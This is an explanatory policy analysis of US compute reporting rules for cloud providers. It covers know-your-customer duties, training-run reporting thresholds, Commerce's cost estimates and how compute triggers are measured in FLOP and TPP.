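# Exemptions, thresholds and safe harbors in compute reporting rules

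## What compute reporting requires and whom it burdens

Compute reporting rules require businesses that supply computing power to find out who is using it and, in some cases, to tell a government. "Compute" is the industry's term for computing power as a quantity that customers can buy by the hour. Governments care about it because criminals and foreign intelligence services rent servers to break into other people's networks, and because developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need very large numbers of specialized chips to train their most capable models. A government that knows who rents the machines has some chance of tracing an attack or learning that a foreign company is training a powerful model.

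But the rules cost money to follow, and nearly everyone who would have to follow them has done nothing wrong. Officials therefore add thresholds and exceptions, any of which may become a loophole. The main examples come from the United States, where the Department of Commerce has proposed one set of duties and put another into force.

### Who rents out computing power

A data-center operator houses computers and keeps them powered, cooled and connected. A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet. Some companies do both, and others lease space or machines from one another. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate the cloud market, which *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts at $600 billion and calls "unregulated".

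Compute reporting duties mostly concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs its own software. Someone who rents an empty server and installs a mail program on it is an IaaS customer, but someone who reads email in a browser is not, because the provider supplies the software.

A reseller rents computing from a provider and rents it out to its own customers. The provider sees an account in the reseller's name and may not know who is using it. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), here called the 2024 cloud proposal, warns that foreign resellers might not track identity at all, which leaves investigators with nobody to serve a legal demand on.

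The proposed definition of IaaS depends on whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined". It includes free trials and cheap virtual servers, so a small web host would clearly be covered. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the definition was vague enough to cover virtually any online service into which a user can type information. That reading looks stretched, because a web form does not let the customer run such software.

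### What the duties are

The most familiar of these duties is to find out and check who a customer is, before or while serving it. Lawyers call this a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a phrase from banking. The 2024 cloud proposal would require each US provider to set out its method in a written customer identification program (CIP). The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logs in from. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control. AGORA, a public tracker of AI laws, reproduces the proposed text under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

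The checks are aimed at foreigners, but providers would have to start with every customer, because they cannot know who is foreign until they ask. Commerce wanted "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American. An account would be exempt only once the provider had verified that the customer and all the beneficial owners were US persons, a category that covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country. An American student trying out a free virtual server would therefore face some check, as would every customer of a small American host with hardly any foreign business.

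The provider would also have to keep the identifying information it collects, and a record of how it verified that information, for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it.

The duty to report large training runs differs in that the provider has to volunteer information. A training run is the process by which an AI model learns from data. If a provider knew that a foreign person was renting its machines to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks, it would have to tell Commerce about the run and who the person was. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. Few customers train very large models, so reports would be rare. The duty depends on what the provider knows, but a company that rents out bare machines often knows little about what runs on them.

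Finally, a license is permission that a business needs in advance. Under Commerce's interim final rule of November 2026 (the 2026 remote-access rule), a business needs one to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data center serving large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a later change of use can also trigger the requirement, even for an operator that had no part in the original export. The requirement applies to the chips, not to the rental of compute, but an operator cannot tell whether it needs a license unless it knows where its customers' parent companies are headquartered. In practice, this gives operators a KYC duty, and the firm advises them to review their customer checks.

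### Which duties are in force

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce had to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers. Its rules also had to let the Secretary of Commerce exempt any provider, or any type of account or customer, including on the ground that it already followed good security practices against abuse.

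The Department of Commerce asked for advice that September and received 21 comments. Most of the commenters who addressed cost expected it to be substantial. According to the department's summary, many hoped to avoid the expense by meeting published best practices, while some opposed any exemptions, saying they would defeat the order's purpose. A few doubted the whole effort, arguing that capable attackers would get past any identity check.

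President Biden extended the scheme to AI with Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order called for the reports on foreign training runs and made US providers responsible for making sure their foreign resellers check identities too. On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a single proposal to carry out both orders. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge, noted that other industries already face similar KYC requirements.

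The proposal stalled after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports, on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), a notice from that March, records the revocation. The notice also extended for a year the national emergency behind Executive Order 13984, which called for the customer checks, and it does not list that order as revoked.

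No final rule or withdrawal notice for Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal appears in the public record. AGORA listed the proposal as proposed and not enacted when it collected the text in March 2025. It is still formally pending after nearly three years, and no provider has ever had to obey it. There is therefore no compliance record, which makes its exceptions much harder to judge.

The 2026 remote-access rule rests on export-control law instead and has been in force since November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. Its terms could still change, because Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

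In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (House of Representatives, 2026), that would have given Commerce 180 days to issue rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to alert the intelligence agencies when an entity tied to a "specified foreign entity" was using their services. The draft contains no minimum size, no compute trigger and no power to grant exemptions.

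Gottheimer did not go ahead with that version, which would have required providers to identify their customers. He and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, instead introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives, on June 30 according to the official record. The bill's official title covers only "exceptions for notifications" to the government. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, explains that current law generally bars providers from handing customer content or records to the government, and that the bill would let them report suspected misuse voluntarily.

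Some descriptions of the bill seem to miss the change. In that same press release, Moolenaar says that the bill will "require" providers to verify their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described a KYC mandate in words that nearly repeat the title of the January draft, so it was probably based on that draft. The official title and the sponsor's explanation are better evidence of what the House received. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and no later action is on record.

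The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 and then needed Senate approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), it would let Commerce control remote access to restricted chips much as it controls their export. Cloud companies had built their compliance systems on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

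### Why exceptions are hard to design

Suppose that a provider must spend a fixed sum F to write its CIP, buy software and train staff, plus a smaller sum v for each customer it checks. With n customers and yearly revenue R, compliance takes up this share of its revenue:

(F + v × n) / R

If revenue grows in step with the number of customers, the part that depends on v stays about the same at any size. The fixed part, F / R, shrinks as the company grows. If F were $100,000, for illustration, it would equal 10 percent of revenue for a provider with revenue of $1 million and 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $1 billion.

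The i2Coalition says most of its members are small or medium-sized. It opposed the proposal and so has reason to stress the burden, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on its claims. A high fixed cost would also help the three companies that already dominate the market. Commerce made some allowance for this in 2024. A CIP would have to suit the provider's size, services and risks, and a business that only resells could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. These provisions reduce the fixed cost, F, but don't eliminate it.

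Exempting small companies altogether, the obvious remedy, would draw bad customers to them. According to Commerce, attackers abandon a server once they have used it and quickly rent a replacement from another US provider. Switching is easy for them. If large providers ask for identification and small ones do not, the small ones will attract bad customers who now avoid the large providers, in addition to the few they already had.

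An exception for small providers helps hackers much more than developers of very large AI models. A campaign of fraudulent emails needs only a handful of cheap servers, which any small host can supply. Training a very large model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, which a small host does not have, although a patient customer might try to spread the work over several accounts or sites. The 2024 cloud proposal was meant to cover both uses with the same definitions.

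### Four ways to ease a duty, and two tests

A compute trigger is an amount of computing power above which a duty begins. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, for example, the license requirement starts when a data center provides the listed companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's power.

A carve-out leaves a class of providers, services or accounts outside a duty from the start. The 2024 cloud proposal, for example, carves out the accounts of verified US persons. Nobody has to apply for this carve-out, but the provider must verify that the account holders are US persons.

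An exemption releases a particular provider from a duty that would otherwise apply, and the government can revoke it. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to excuse it from the customer identification program (CIP) requirements because it already ran a good program for deterring abuse.

A safe harbor protects a provider from liability but doesn't remove its duty to comply. If a regulator publishes steps for checking a passport, and a provider follows every one but still accepts an expert forgery, the safe harbor spares it the penalty. The provider still had to do the checks, and it must do them again for the next customer.

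Exemptions, thresholds and safe harbors can be judged by how much cost and trouble they spare honest providers and customers, and by how much easier they make it for a determined user to get computing power without the identification, report or license that the rule demands. The exemption for US persons does poorly on both tests. It saves less than it seems to, because the provider must look into every customer before applying it, and it gives a foreign user a reason to find a convincing American front.

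The burden of a reporting rule is easier to measure than the effect of its loopholes, because companies can count hours and invoices, while successful evasion goes unreported. Estimates of evasion have to rely on reasoning about what a determined user would try and on the experience of banks, which have had to identify their customers for years.

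## Estimating what the duties cost a provider

The Department of Commerce estimated that its 2024 cloud proposal would cost American providers a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, so the estimate is close to useless as a forecast. It is still worth reading closely, because Commerce listed its assumptions for each task, including the hours required, and readers can check which ones raise or lower the total.

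Most of the spread between the low and high cost estimates comes from the number of firms. About 92 times as many firms would have to write a customer identification program (CIP) in the high case as in the low case, while the cost to an average firm is about seven times as high.

### How many firms

For the low case, Commerce counted 25 firms, a "core group" of IaaS providers operating in the United States. It assumed that they sell everything directly, that no American resellers exist, and that a fifth of the firms already had a suitable program, leaving 20 without one.

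For the high estimate, Commerce added the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau listed in 2020 as telecommunications resellers, which buy network capacity and sell phone or data service under their own names. Commerce conceded that most of them probably don't resell IaaS, but it counted them all because, in principle, any of them could.

So the high case mostly counts the wrong industry. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade group, pointed to a different Census category, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting and has over 17,000 entries. That category is also too broad, since a firm can process data for clients without renting out servers, but it includes web hosts, which the proposal would clearly cover. At Commerce's high-case average of about $93,000 per firm, 17,000 firms would spend about $1.6 billion a year. This is surely too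 high as well, but it shows that the total could exceed $171.7 million.

The small-business analysis, which US law requires for a rule like this one, has the same gap. Commerce wrote that four large providers dominate the market and that it was "difficult to ascertain" how many small ones there are. It reported that 99 percent of telecommunications resellers have fewer than 500 employees, but that figure covers phone companies. Commerce never compared the cost of compliance with a small provider's revenue, which would show whether the provider could afford it.

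### What each firm would have to do

Commerce priced labor at two rates, $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Both are average wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, doubled to cover benefits and overhead. Commerce then estimated the hours needed for seven tasks. In the last column below, the one-time costs are spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate.

| Task | How often | Hours per firm | Cost per firm | All firms, per year |
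|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Once | 12 | $1,806 | $3,004 to $397,308 |
| Writing the CIP | Once | 80 | $9,440 | $25,122 to $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | Yearly | 33 to 330 | $3,894 to $38,940 | $77,880 to $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | Yearly | 36 to 312 | $4,872 to $39,624 | $97,440 to $72.8 million |
| Certifying compliance to Commerce | Yearly | 13 to 29 | $1,729 to $3,617 | $34,580 to $6.6 million |
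| Instructing foreign resellers | Once | 130 | $15,730 | $13,082 to $2.9 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | Yearly | 28 to 80 | $4,084 to $11,000 | $25,525 to $15.2 million |

The low column adds up to $276,633. Commerce's figure of $270,672 is trivially smaller because Commerce used a 3 percent discount rate. Its published range runs from the low total at 3 percent to the high total at 7 percent.

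On these figures, a provider with no foreign resellers and no AI training to report would spend between $22,000 and $93,000 in its first year. A company with a few million dollars in revenue could probably afford that, though the expense would be noticeable.

Some of the assumptions are odd. In the low case, 13 firms read the rule but 20 write a program to comply with it. Commerce explained this by saying that many firms already collect similar information. But the companies that answered its 2021 request for advice had told it that providers collect no uniform set of data and normally require only an email address and a means of payment.

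The largest item in the high case is updating the written program, which costs slightly more than all the customer checks combined. Commerce reached that figure by assuming that a firm might revise its program three times a year and spend 104 hours on each revision, more than the 80 hours it allowed for writing the original.

Commerce's estimate omits other costs. Commerce said that running a CIP includes maintaining a secure system for records and searching government lists of known attackers, but it priced only the minutes an employee spends on each new account. It assigned all 80 hours for writing the program to an operations manager and none to a lawyer or an engineer, although its estimate for every later revision includes lawyers.

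The estimate for foreign resellers has a different weakness, which is that it allows 130 hours per provider whether the provider has one foreign reseller or several hundred. Commerce used a flat figure because it said it could not tell how many foreign resellers there are, as providers treat the number as confidential.

At least one assumption could make the total too high rather than too low. Commerce assumed that each firm would write its own program. The total would fall if many firms adopted a supplier's program or obtained an exemption instead.

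The proposal also estimates the burden in hours, as another law on government paperwork requires. Commerce expected firms to spend 245,229 hours learning about the rule and writing and first running the programs, then 84,494 hours a year updating and certifying them. Dealing with foreign resellers and training reports would take another 127,328 hours. Commerce averaged its low and high cases to get these figures, so they are no more certain than the dollar range, even though each is a single number. The midpoint between 20 and 1,837 firms is about 929, which doesn't match any group of companies anyone has identified. The hours also allow for only one update a year, while the high dollar estimate allows for three.

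Commerce estimated the government's own costs at $409,200, based on two employees each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The published total would be correct if each employee spent four hours per notification.

### The alternatives Commerce considered

An agency is supposed to look for cheaper ways to reach the same goal. Commerce listed three options, one of which was the proposal itself. It rejected doing nothing because under both executive orders the Secretary "shall propose" regulations, and it rejected exempting small firms as a class, reasoning that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. That left the proposal, in which the main relief was an exemption program.

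Some options fall between exempting every small firm and exempting none, such as a later starting date for small providers or a shorter list of required details for cheap accounts. Commerce did not estimate the cost of either. It also did not estimate the cost of the exemption program, so its figures don't help a provider decide, in Commerce's words, "whether it is less burdensome" to write a CIP or to apply for an exemption.

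Commerce also gave no dollar estimate of the rule's benefits. It said that cyberattacks cost a great deal but that it lacked the data to put a value on what the rule would prevent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition emphasized this gap and quoted a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse. If that is right, even a cost of $270,672 is too much, but $171.7 million would be cheap if the checks prevented one serious attack on a power grid each year.

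### The price of one check

The main dispute is over the cost of checking one foreign customer. Commerce assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes to collect and verify the customer's details, which comes to $39 at the manager's rate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition responded with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells them compliance software. According to the coalition, the banks needed 31 to 210 days to complete a single review, at a cost of $500 to $4,500, or about 13 to 115 times Commerce's estimate.

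Commerce's 20 minutes counts only working time, so 31 calendar days is a poor comparison. Much of that time presumably goes on waiting for the client to send documents. The survey's staffing figures are more useful. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, 97 percent of the banks reported teams of 500 to 3,000 full-time employees for this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even the combination that gives the least labor per review, 500 people doing 4,000 reviews a month, works out to about 20 hours of someone's time for each review, or 60 times what Commerce allowed.

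But a 20-hour review fits a corporate client with several layers of owners in several countries, where the bank needs to understand how the business makes its money. An ordinary checking account doesn't take 31 days to open. The foreign customers of a cheap server host are mostly individuals and tiny businesses, so the survey is a bad guide for them. Fenergo also has a commercial interest in showing that manual reviews are slow and expensive.

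The Internet Infrastructure Coalition has a stronger case on business customers, whose beneficial owners a provider would have to verify and keep track of. It says that providers rarely if ever ask about owners now and that many companies regard the information as confidential. Even a listed company publishes only its direct shareholders, so a provider couldn't find out in twenty minutes whether someone controls a quarter of it through another company.

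Commerce's single average combines individuals and companies without showing the share of each. If one foreign account in ten belonged to a company that needed a $500 review and the rest cost $39 each, the average would be $85. If half the accounts needed that review, it would be about $270. A useful estimate would have priced individuals and companies separately, and Commerce could have asked providers for the proportions.

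For a simple check on one person, $39 may be too high an estimate, because it is based on a manager's pay rate and the check is clerical work that software can mostly do. A provider that buys the software spends less on each check but has to pay to install it.

The number of checks is in doubt too. Commerce assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts per firm each year and cited no source for either figure. In reply, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition mentioned nearly 200 million live websites and billions of virtual private network (VPN) users. These worldwide totals include foreign providers' customers and people who signed up years ago, so they can't replace Commerce's estimate, but they make 1,000 look low for a host that sells cheap accounts to the public.

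Commerce's table has no line for confirming that American customers are American. The coalition expects cautious providers to demand documents from every customer, because the proposal carries civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation and doesn't specify what evidence is enough. Commerce surely hoped for a lighter check. Whatever check a provider chooses, it will have to carry it out for most of its customers.

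### The price of setting up

Estimates of set-up costs differ as widely as estimates of the cost of checks, and for a small provider the difference in set-up costs matters more. Commerce estimates that writing a CIP costs $9,440. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million.

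The coalition reasons that most sign-up pages are built to take payments, so to check identity documents, a provider would have to hire a specialist vendor and connect the vendor's system to its own sign-up process. It would also have to securely store copies of passports and ownership records for years after a customer leaves.

Still, this is one estimate, without a breakdown, from an unnamed member of a coalition that opposed the proposal. At Commerce's $118 an hour, a full year of one person's time costs about $245,000, so the rest of the million would have to be more engineers, vendor fees or storage. A few hundred thousand dollars seems a fair guess for a host that wants an automated system, though there is little evidence. Commerce's figure is harder to defend because it includes no engineering costs.

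Adding the highest figures together would overstate the cost. A provider can check customers by hand, which takes little set-up but a lot of labor, or pay for automation and then spend much less on each customer. Adding $1 million for the software to 20 minutes of a manager's time per account therefore counts some of the same work twice.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition listed other costs that a compliance budget would leave out. Customers who value their privacy, or who won't reveal their owners, could move to foreign providers that don't ask for this information. Staff who now look for signs of abuse could end up processing documents instead. Both seem likely to happen to some degree. The coalition didn't estimate how many customers would leave, so it's impossible to tell whether losing them would cost more than the checks.

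### Three example providers

Three invented providers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

The server host rents out cheap virtual servers. It has 20,000 accounts, 30 percent of them foreign, and charges an average of $10 a month for each, so its yearly revenue is $2.4 million.

The GPU cloud rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models. It has only 300 customers, most of them companies and 40 percent of them foreign. Customers spend an average of $200,000 a year each, for a total of $60 million.

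The very large cloud has two million accounts of its own, 30 percent of them foreign, and revenue in the billions. It also sells through many resellers, including 400 foreign ones, and doesn't know who their customers are.

The host has 6,000 foreign accounts. Checking each of them once costs $234,000 at Commerce's figure of $39 a check, which is almost a tenth of the host's annual revenue. At $500 a check, the low end of the bank survey, it costs $3 million, which is more than the host's annual revenue.

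The foreign accounts bring in only $720,000 a year, so a sensible owner would close them rather than pay the $3 million. This limits what a provider will spend on checks. Above that limit, the burden falls on honest foreign customers, who lose their servers. Even at $39, a check costs about four months of revenue from the average account. The host would probably keep its long-standing foreign customers but hesitate to offer free trials.

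These are the costs of checking everyone once. In later years, the host would check only new customers. If a quarter of its accounts turned over each year, it would have 1,500 new foreign customers, already more than the 1,000 in Commerce's high case, and checking them would cost $58,500. Two minutes of a manager's time on each of its 14,000 American accounts would add about $55,000.

The picture changes once the cost of setting up is included. With F and v again as the fixed cost and the cost of a check, N as the number of accounts and s as the foreign share, the cost per account is

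F / N + v × s

The table shows the cost per account of setting up a program and checking every foreign customer once. The fixed cost is $11,246, Commerce's estimate for reading the rule and writing the CIP.

| Provider | Accounts (foreign) | Commerce's fixed cost, $39 a check | $1 million fixed cost, $39 a check | $1 million fixed cost, $500 a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server host | 20,000 (6,000) | $12 | $62 | $200 |
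| GPU cloud | 300 (120) | $53 | $3,349 | $3,533 |
| Very large cloud | 2,000,000 (600,000) | $12 | $12 | $151 |

On Commerce's figures, the host and the very large cloud pay almost the same per account, so there is little reason to worry about small firms. With a fixed cost of $1 million, the host pays five times as much per account as the very large cloud. In reality the very large cloud would spend more than $1 million, but even $20 million would come to only $10 per account. A host a tenth the size of the example, with 2,000 accounts, would pay $512 per account, more than the average customer pays in four years. It would have to close, give up foreign customers or find a cheaper way to comply.

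The GPU cloud has by far the highest cost per account, but of the two smaller companies, it can better afford the duties. Its total bill in the last column is $1.06 million, under 2 percent of its revenue. The host, which has many small customers, faces a bill of $4 million, or 167 percent of its revenue. Cost as a share of revenue is therefore a better measure than cost per account when providers sell very different things.

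The weak point in Commerce's estimate for the very large cloud is the $15,730 it allowed for instructing all 400 foreign resellers. If each reseller took up eight hours of a manager's time, the cost would be $377,600. That is 24 times that allowance, though still a very small expense for a company of this size.

### Small totals and large bills

The total cost of a rule is the number of firms it covers multiplied by the average cost to each, so a rule can have a very small total because it applies to very few firms. In Commerce's low case, for example, the total is $276,633 across 20 firms, or about $14,000 each. That total doesn't show whether any of the 20 would struggle to pay its share, as a firm close to bankruptcy might.

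Rules about very large AI systems nearly always have small total costs because they cover few organizations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule that would have required developers of powerful AI models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it. Suppose a rule like this covers ten organizations and takes them 5,000 hours a year in total. At $118 an hour, the total cost is $590,000, which is small relative to the economy. Each organization, though, spends an average of 500 hours, worth $59,000. A leading AI company could easily absorb that, but a university laboratory that owned a large enough cluster might have to take it out of a researcher's salary.

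The 2026 remote-access rule also applies to few businesses but requires more of each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in China and the other listed countries. This sounds more demanding than the 2024 cloud proposal, which covers owners of a quarter or more. The bank survey is a reasonable comparison here, because the customers are companies and the provider must find out who owns or controls them. If the GPU cloud had to review all 300 of its customers at $500 to $4,500 each, it would spend between $150,000 and $1.35 million, or at most 2.25 percent of its revenue.

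Labor may not be the main expense under that rule. A data center that was already supplying large amounts of compute to companies from the listed countries has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve those companies from the rest, which could mean rebuilding part of a network. An operator might also turn a customer away to avoid the trouble. The GPU cloud gives up $200,000 a year when it turns away one average customer, more than twice the average provider's compliance cost in Commerce's high estimate for the 2024 cloud proposal.

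## Choosing what a compute trigger measures and where it is set

A provider's costs depend largely on how many customers it has to check or report. Where a duty concerns AI training, a compute trigger determines that number. Officials drafting the trigger have to choose a unit, a level and a way to change the level later. The unit deserves the most care, because a business can comply only if it can tell when a customer has crossed the trigger.

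### What a provider can see

The developer of an AI model knows how many operations (FLOP) its training run will take, so total FLOP is a sensible unit for a duty that falls on developers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, developers of advanced models fix a "compute budget" before training starts.

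A trigger based on a training run's total compute works poorly for cloud providers. They know which chips a customer rented and for how long, but usually not whether the customer is training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. If the customer splits a training run between two providers, neither can see the total.

The peak speed of a cluster, in FLOP per second, is much easier to establish. The owner multiplies the speed on the chip's data sheet by the number of chips, and nobody has to look at the workload. But peak speed measures only what a cluster could do, so a cluster running a chatbot counts the same as one training the largest model in the world. The rule also has to define which machines belong to one cluster and which of the several speeds on the data sheet to use.

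TPP deals with most of the data-sheet problem because it multiplies the speed by the bit length of the operation. A chip seller can calculate it before shipping, which makes it convenient for export controls, and a cloud provider can add it up for the chips it rents to each customer. Like peak speed, TPP doesn't measure how long the chips are used, so a customer that rents 1,000 chips for an afternoon has the same TPP as one that rents them for a year.

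Chip-hours take account of time, and providers already list them on invoices. None of the US triggers described below uses them, which is a little surprising because they are the best link between what a provider can observe and the size of a training run. A new chip does far more computation in an hour than an old one, so a rule based on chip-hours would need to use a conversion table or weight each hour by the chip's TPP. The rule would also count machines that a customer reserved but left idle, though few customers pay for thousands of idle chips for long.

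Money is the easiest unit to observe but the least precise measure of compute. The price of the same work varies with contract length and discounts, and a developer may get compute through an investment deal instead of paying cash. A dollar limit could still serve as a rough filter. The average customer of the GPU cloud in the earlier example spends $200,000 a year. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that keeps about 11 chips busy all year, which is too few to train a leading model, so there is no need to inspect the customer's workload.

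### The triggers that US officials have written

Executive Order 14110 set the thresholds that later rules repeated. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in one data center and connected at over 100 gigabits per second. The order required the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

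Until Commerce decided otherwise, the order's rule for cloud providers counted a foreign customer's training run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The cluster condition would have helped providers because they know what clusters they have, and those without a large enough one would have had nothing to report. However, a cluster with half the required speed, working at 40 percent of its peak, could complete 10^26 operations in 58 days without triggering a report.

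The 2024 cloud proposal defined the models it covered mainly by what they could do, such as help with social engineering or with finding software flaws. It left the technical conditions to later notices. The Department of Commerce said only that these conditions might include a threshold for the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data.

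Without a number, that definition is of little use to a provider, because even a small model can write a convincing fraudulent email. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 also removed the default of 10^26, so the pending proposal now has no compute trigger. If Commerce chooses one, a threshold that counts only pre-training compute would miss the later stages of training, which the proposal's definition of training includes.

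Commerce's September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners, published in the Federal Register (2024), was more precise. It kept 10^26 operations for training runs and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it kept 10^20 operations per second, raised the network condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data center. Fast links matter because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, while machines that host unrelated websites don't. The higher network threshold would exempt more clusters built for ordinary work, but a developer could avoid the cluster trigger by using slower links and accepting some delay in training.

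A company that crossed either threshold would have to notify Commerce every quarter and include its plans for the next six months. After it dropped below the threshold, it would still have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report. Commerce expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy. The order behind the proposal was revoked four months later.

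The AI Diffusion Rule used TPP. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for small quantities. A recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a license, unless the recipient, its headquarters or its ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security described such quantities as "well below" what it takes to train the most advanced models. Shipments from all exporters counted toward this limit, and the recipient had to certify that it was still under it. Exporters also had to notify the bureau of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP.

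The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The allowance never operated in practice, so there is no evidence of how many buyers would have stayed just below it. The 12 million TPP trigger in the 2026 remote-access rule uses the same unit but counts the computing power a data center provides, not the chips it receives.

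### Converting chips into operations

These triggers are hard to compare until they are expressed in the same chips. The size of a training run is

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100 percent because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. For a large training run, 40 percent is a reasonable assumption.

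The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and has about 15,832 TPP. Dividing TPP by 16 gives the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, 989.5 trillion operations per second. Dividing by 8 gives its speed with less precise 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about ten months on 10,000 chips.

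The assumed number format changes some of the results and not others:

| Quantity | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| H100-hours for 10^26 operations | 70 million | 35 million |
| H100s in 26.9 million TPP | 1,699 | 1,699 |
| Operations by 1,699 H100s in a year | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| H100s in 12 million TPP | 758 | 758 |
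| Operations by 758 H100s in a year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The TPP rows don't change, because halving the bit length doubles the speed and the product stays the same. The cluster row changes by a factor of two, and could change by another factor of two if the owner uses speeds "with sparsity". Chipmakers advertise these speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation. Executive Order 14110 didn't mention sparsity, so an owner who used the largest figure on the data sheet would have concluded that about 25,000 H100s required a report, while one who used 16-bit speeds without sparsity would have put the threshold at 101,000.

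The September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register settled part of this by specifying speeds "without sparsity". It also counted a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Counting it as one would halve the apparent size of every training run. But the proposal didn't specify a bit length, so an owner with between 50,500 and 101,000 H100s would still have been unsure whether to report.

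Even specialists confuse operations per second with total operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as operations per second, but its values, from 10^24 to 10^26, only make sense as totals for a training run. Read literally, the highest value would require a cluster a million times faster than the reporting threshold for clusters in Executive Order 14110.

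A provider can use the same arithmetic to rule customers out. Even if the chips ran constantly at their peak 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations would take 14 million H100-hours. A customer that has bought fewer hours than that can't have completed such a run on the provider's machines, whatever software it ran. The provider can therefore use its invoices to clear nearly everyone and question only the rest.

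Very few of the GPU cloud's 300 customers would reach 10^26 operations in a year. At $2 an hour, its revenue of $60 million represents 30 million H100-hours a year. A customer would have to buy nearly half of those hours to have any chance of reaching 10^26 operations within the year. On the more realistic assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the whole company would need more than two years to do it.

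The 12 million TPP trigger is much easier to reach. The GPU cloud would need about 3,400 H100s to supply those hours, and it would reach the trigger if companies from the listed countries were renting 758 of them, or 22 percent. Those 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a trigger this low has little to do with the largest training runs. It also covers companies that train mid-range models or only run existing ones, and a provider far too small to host a leading developer may have to take it into account.

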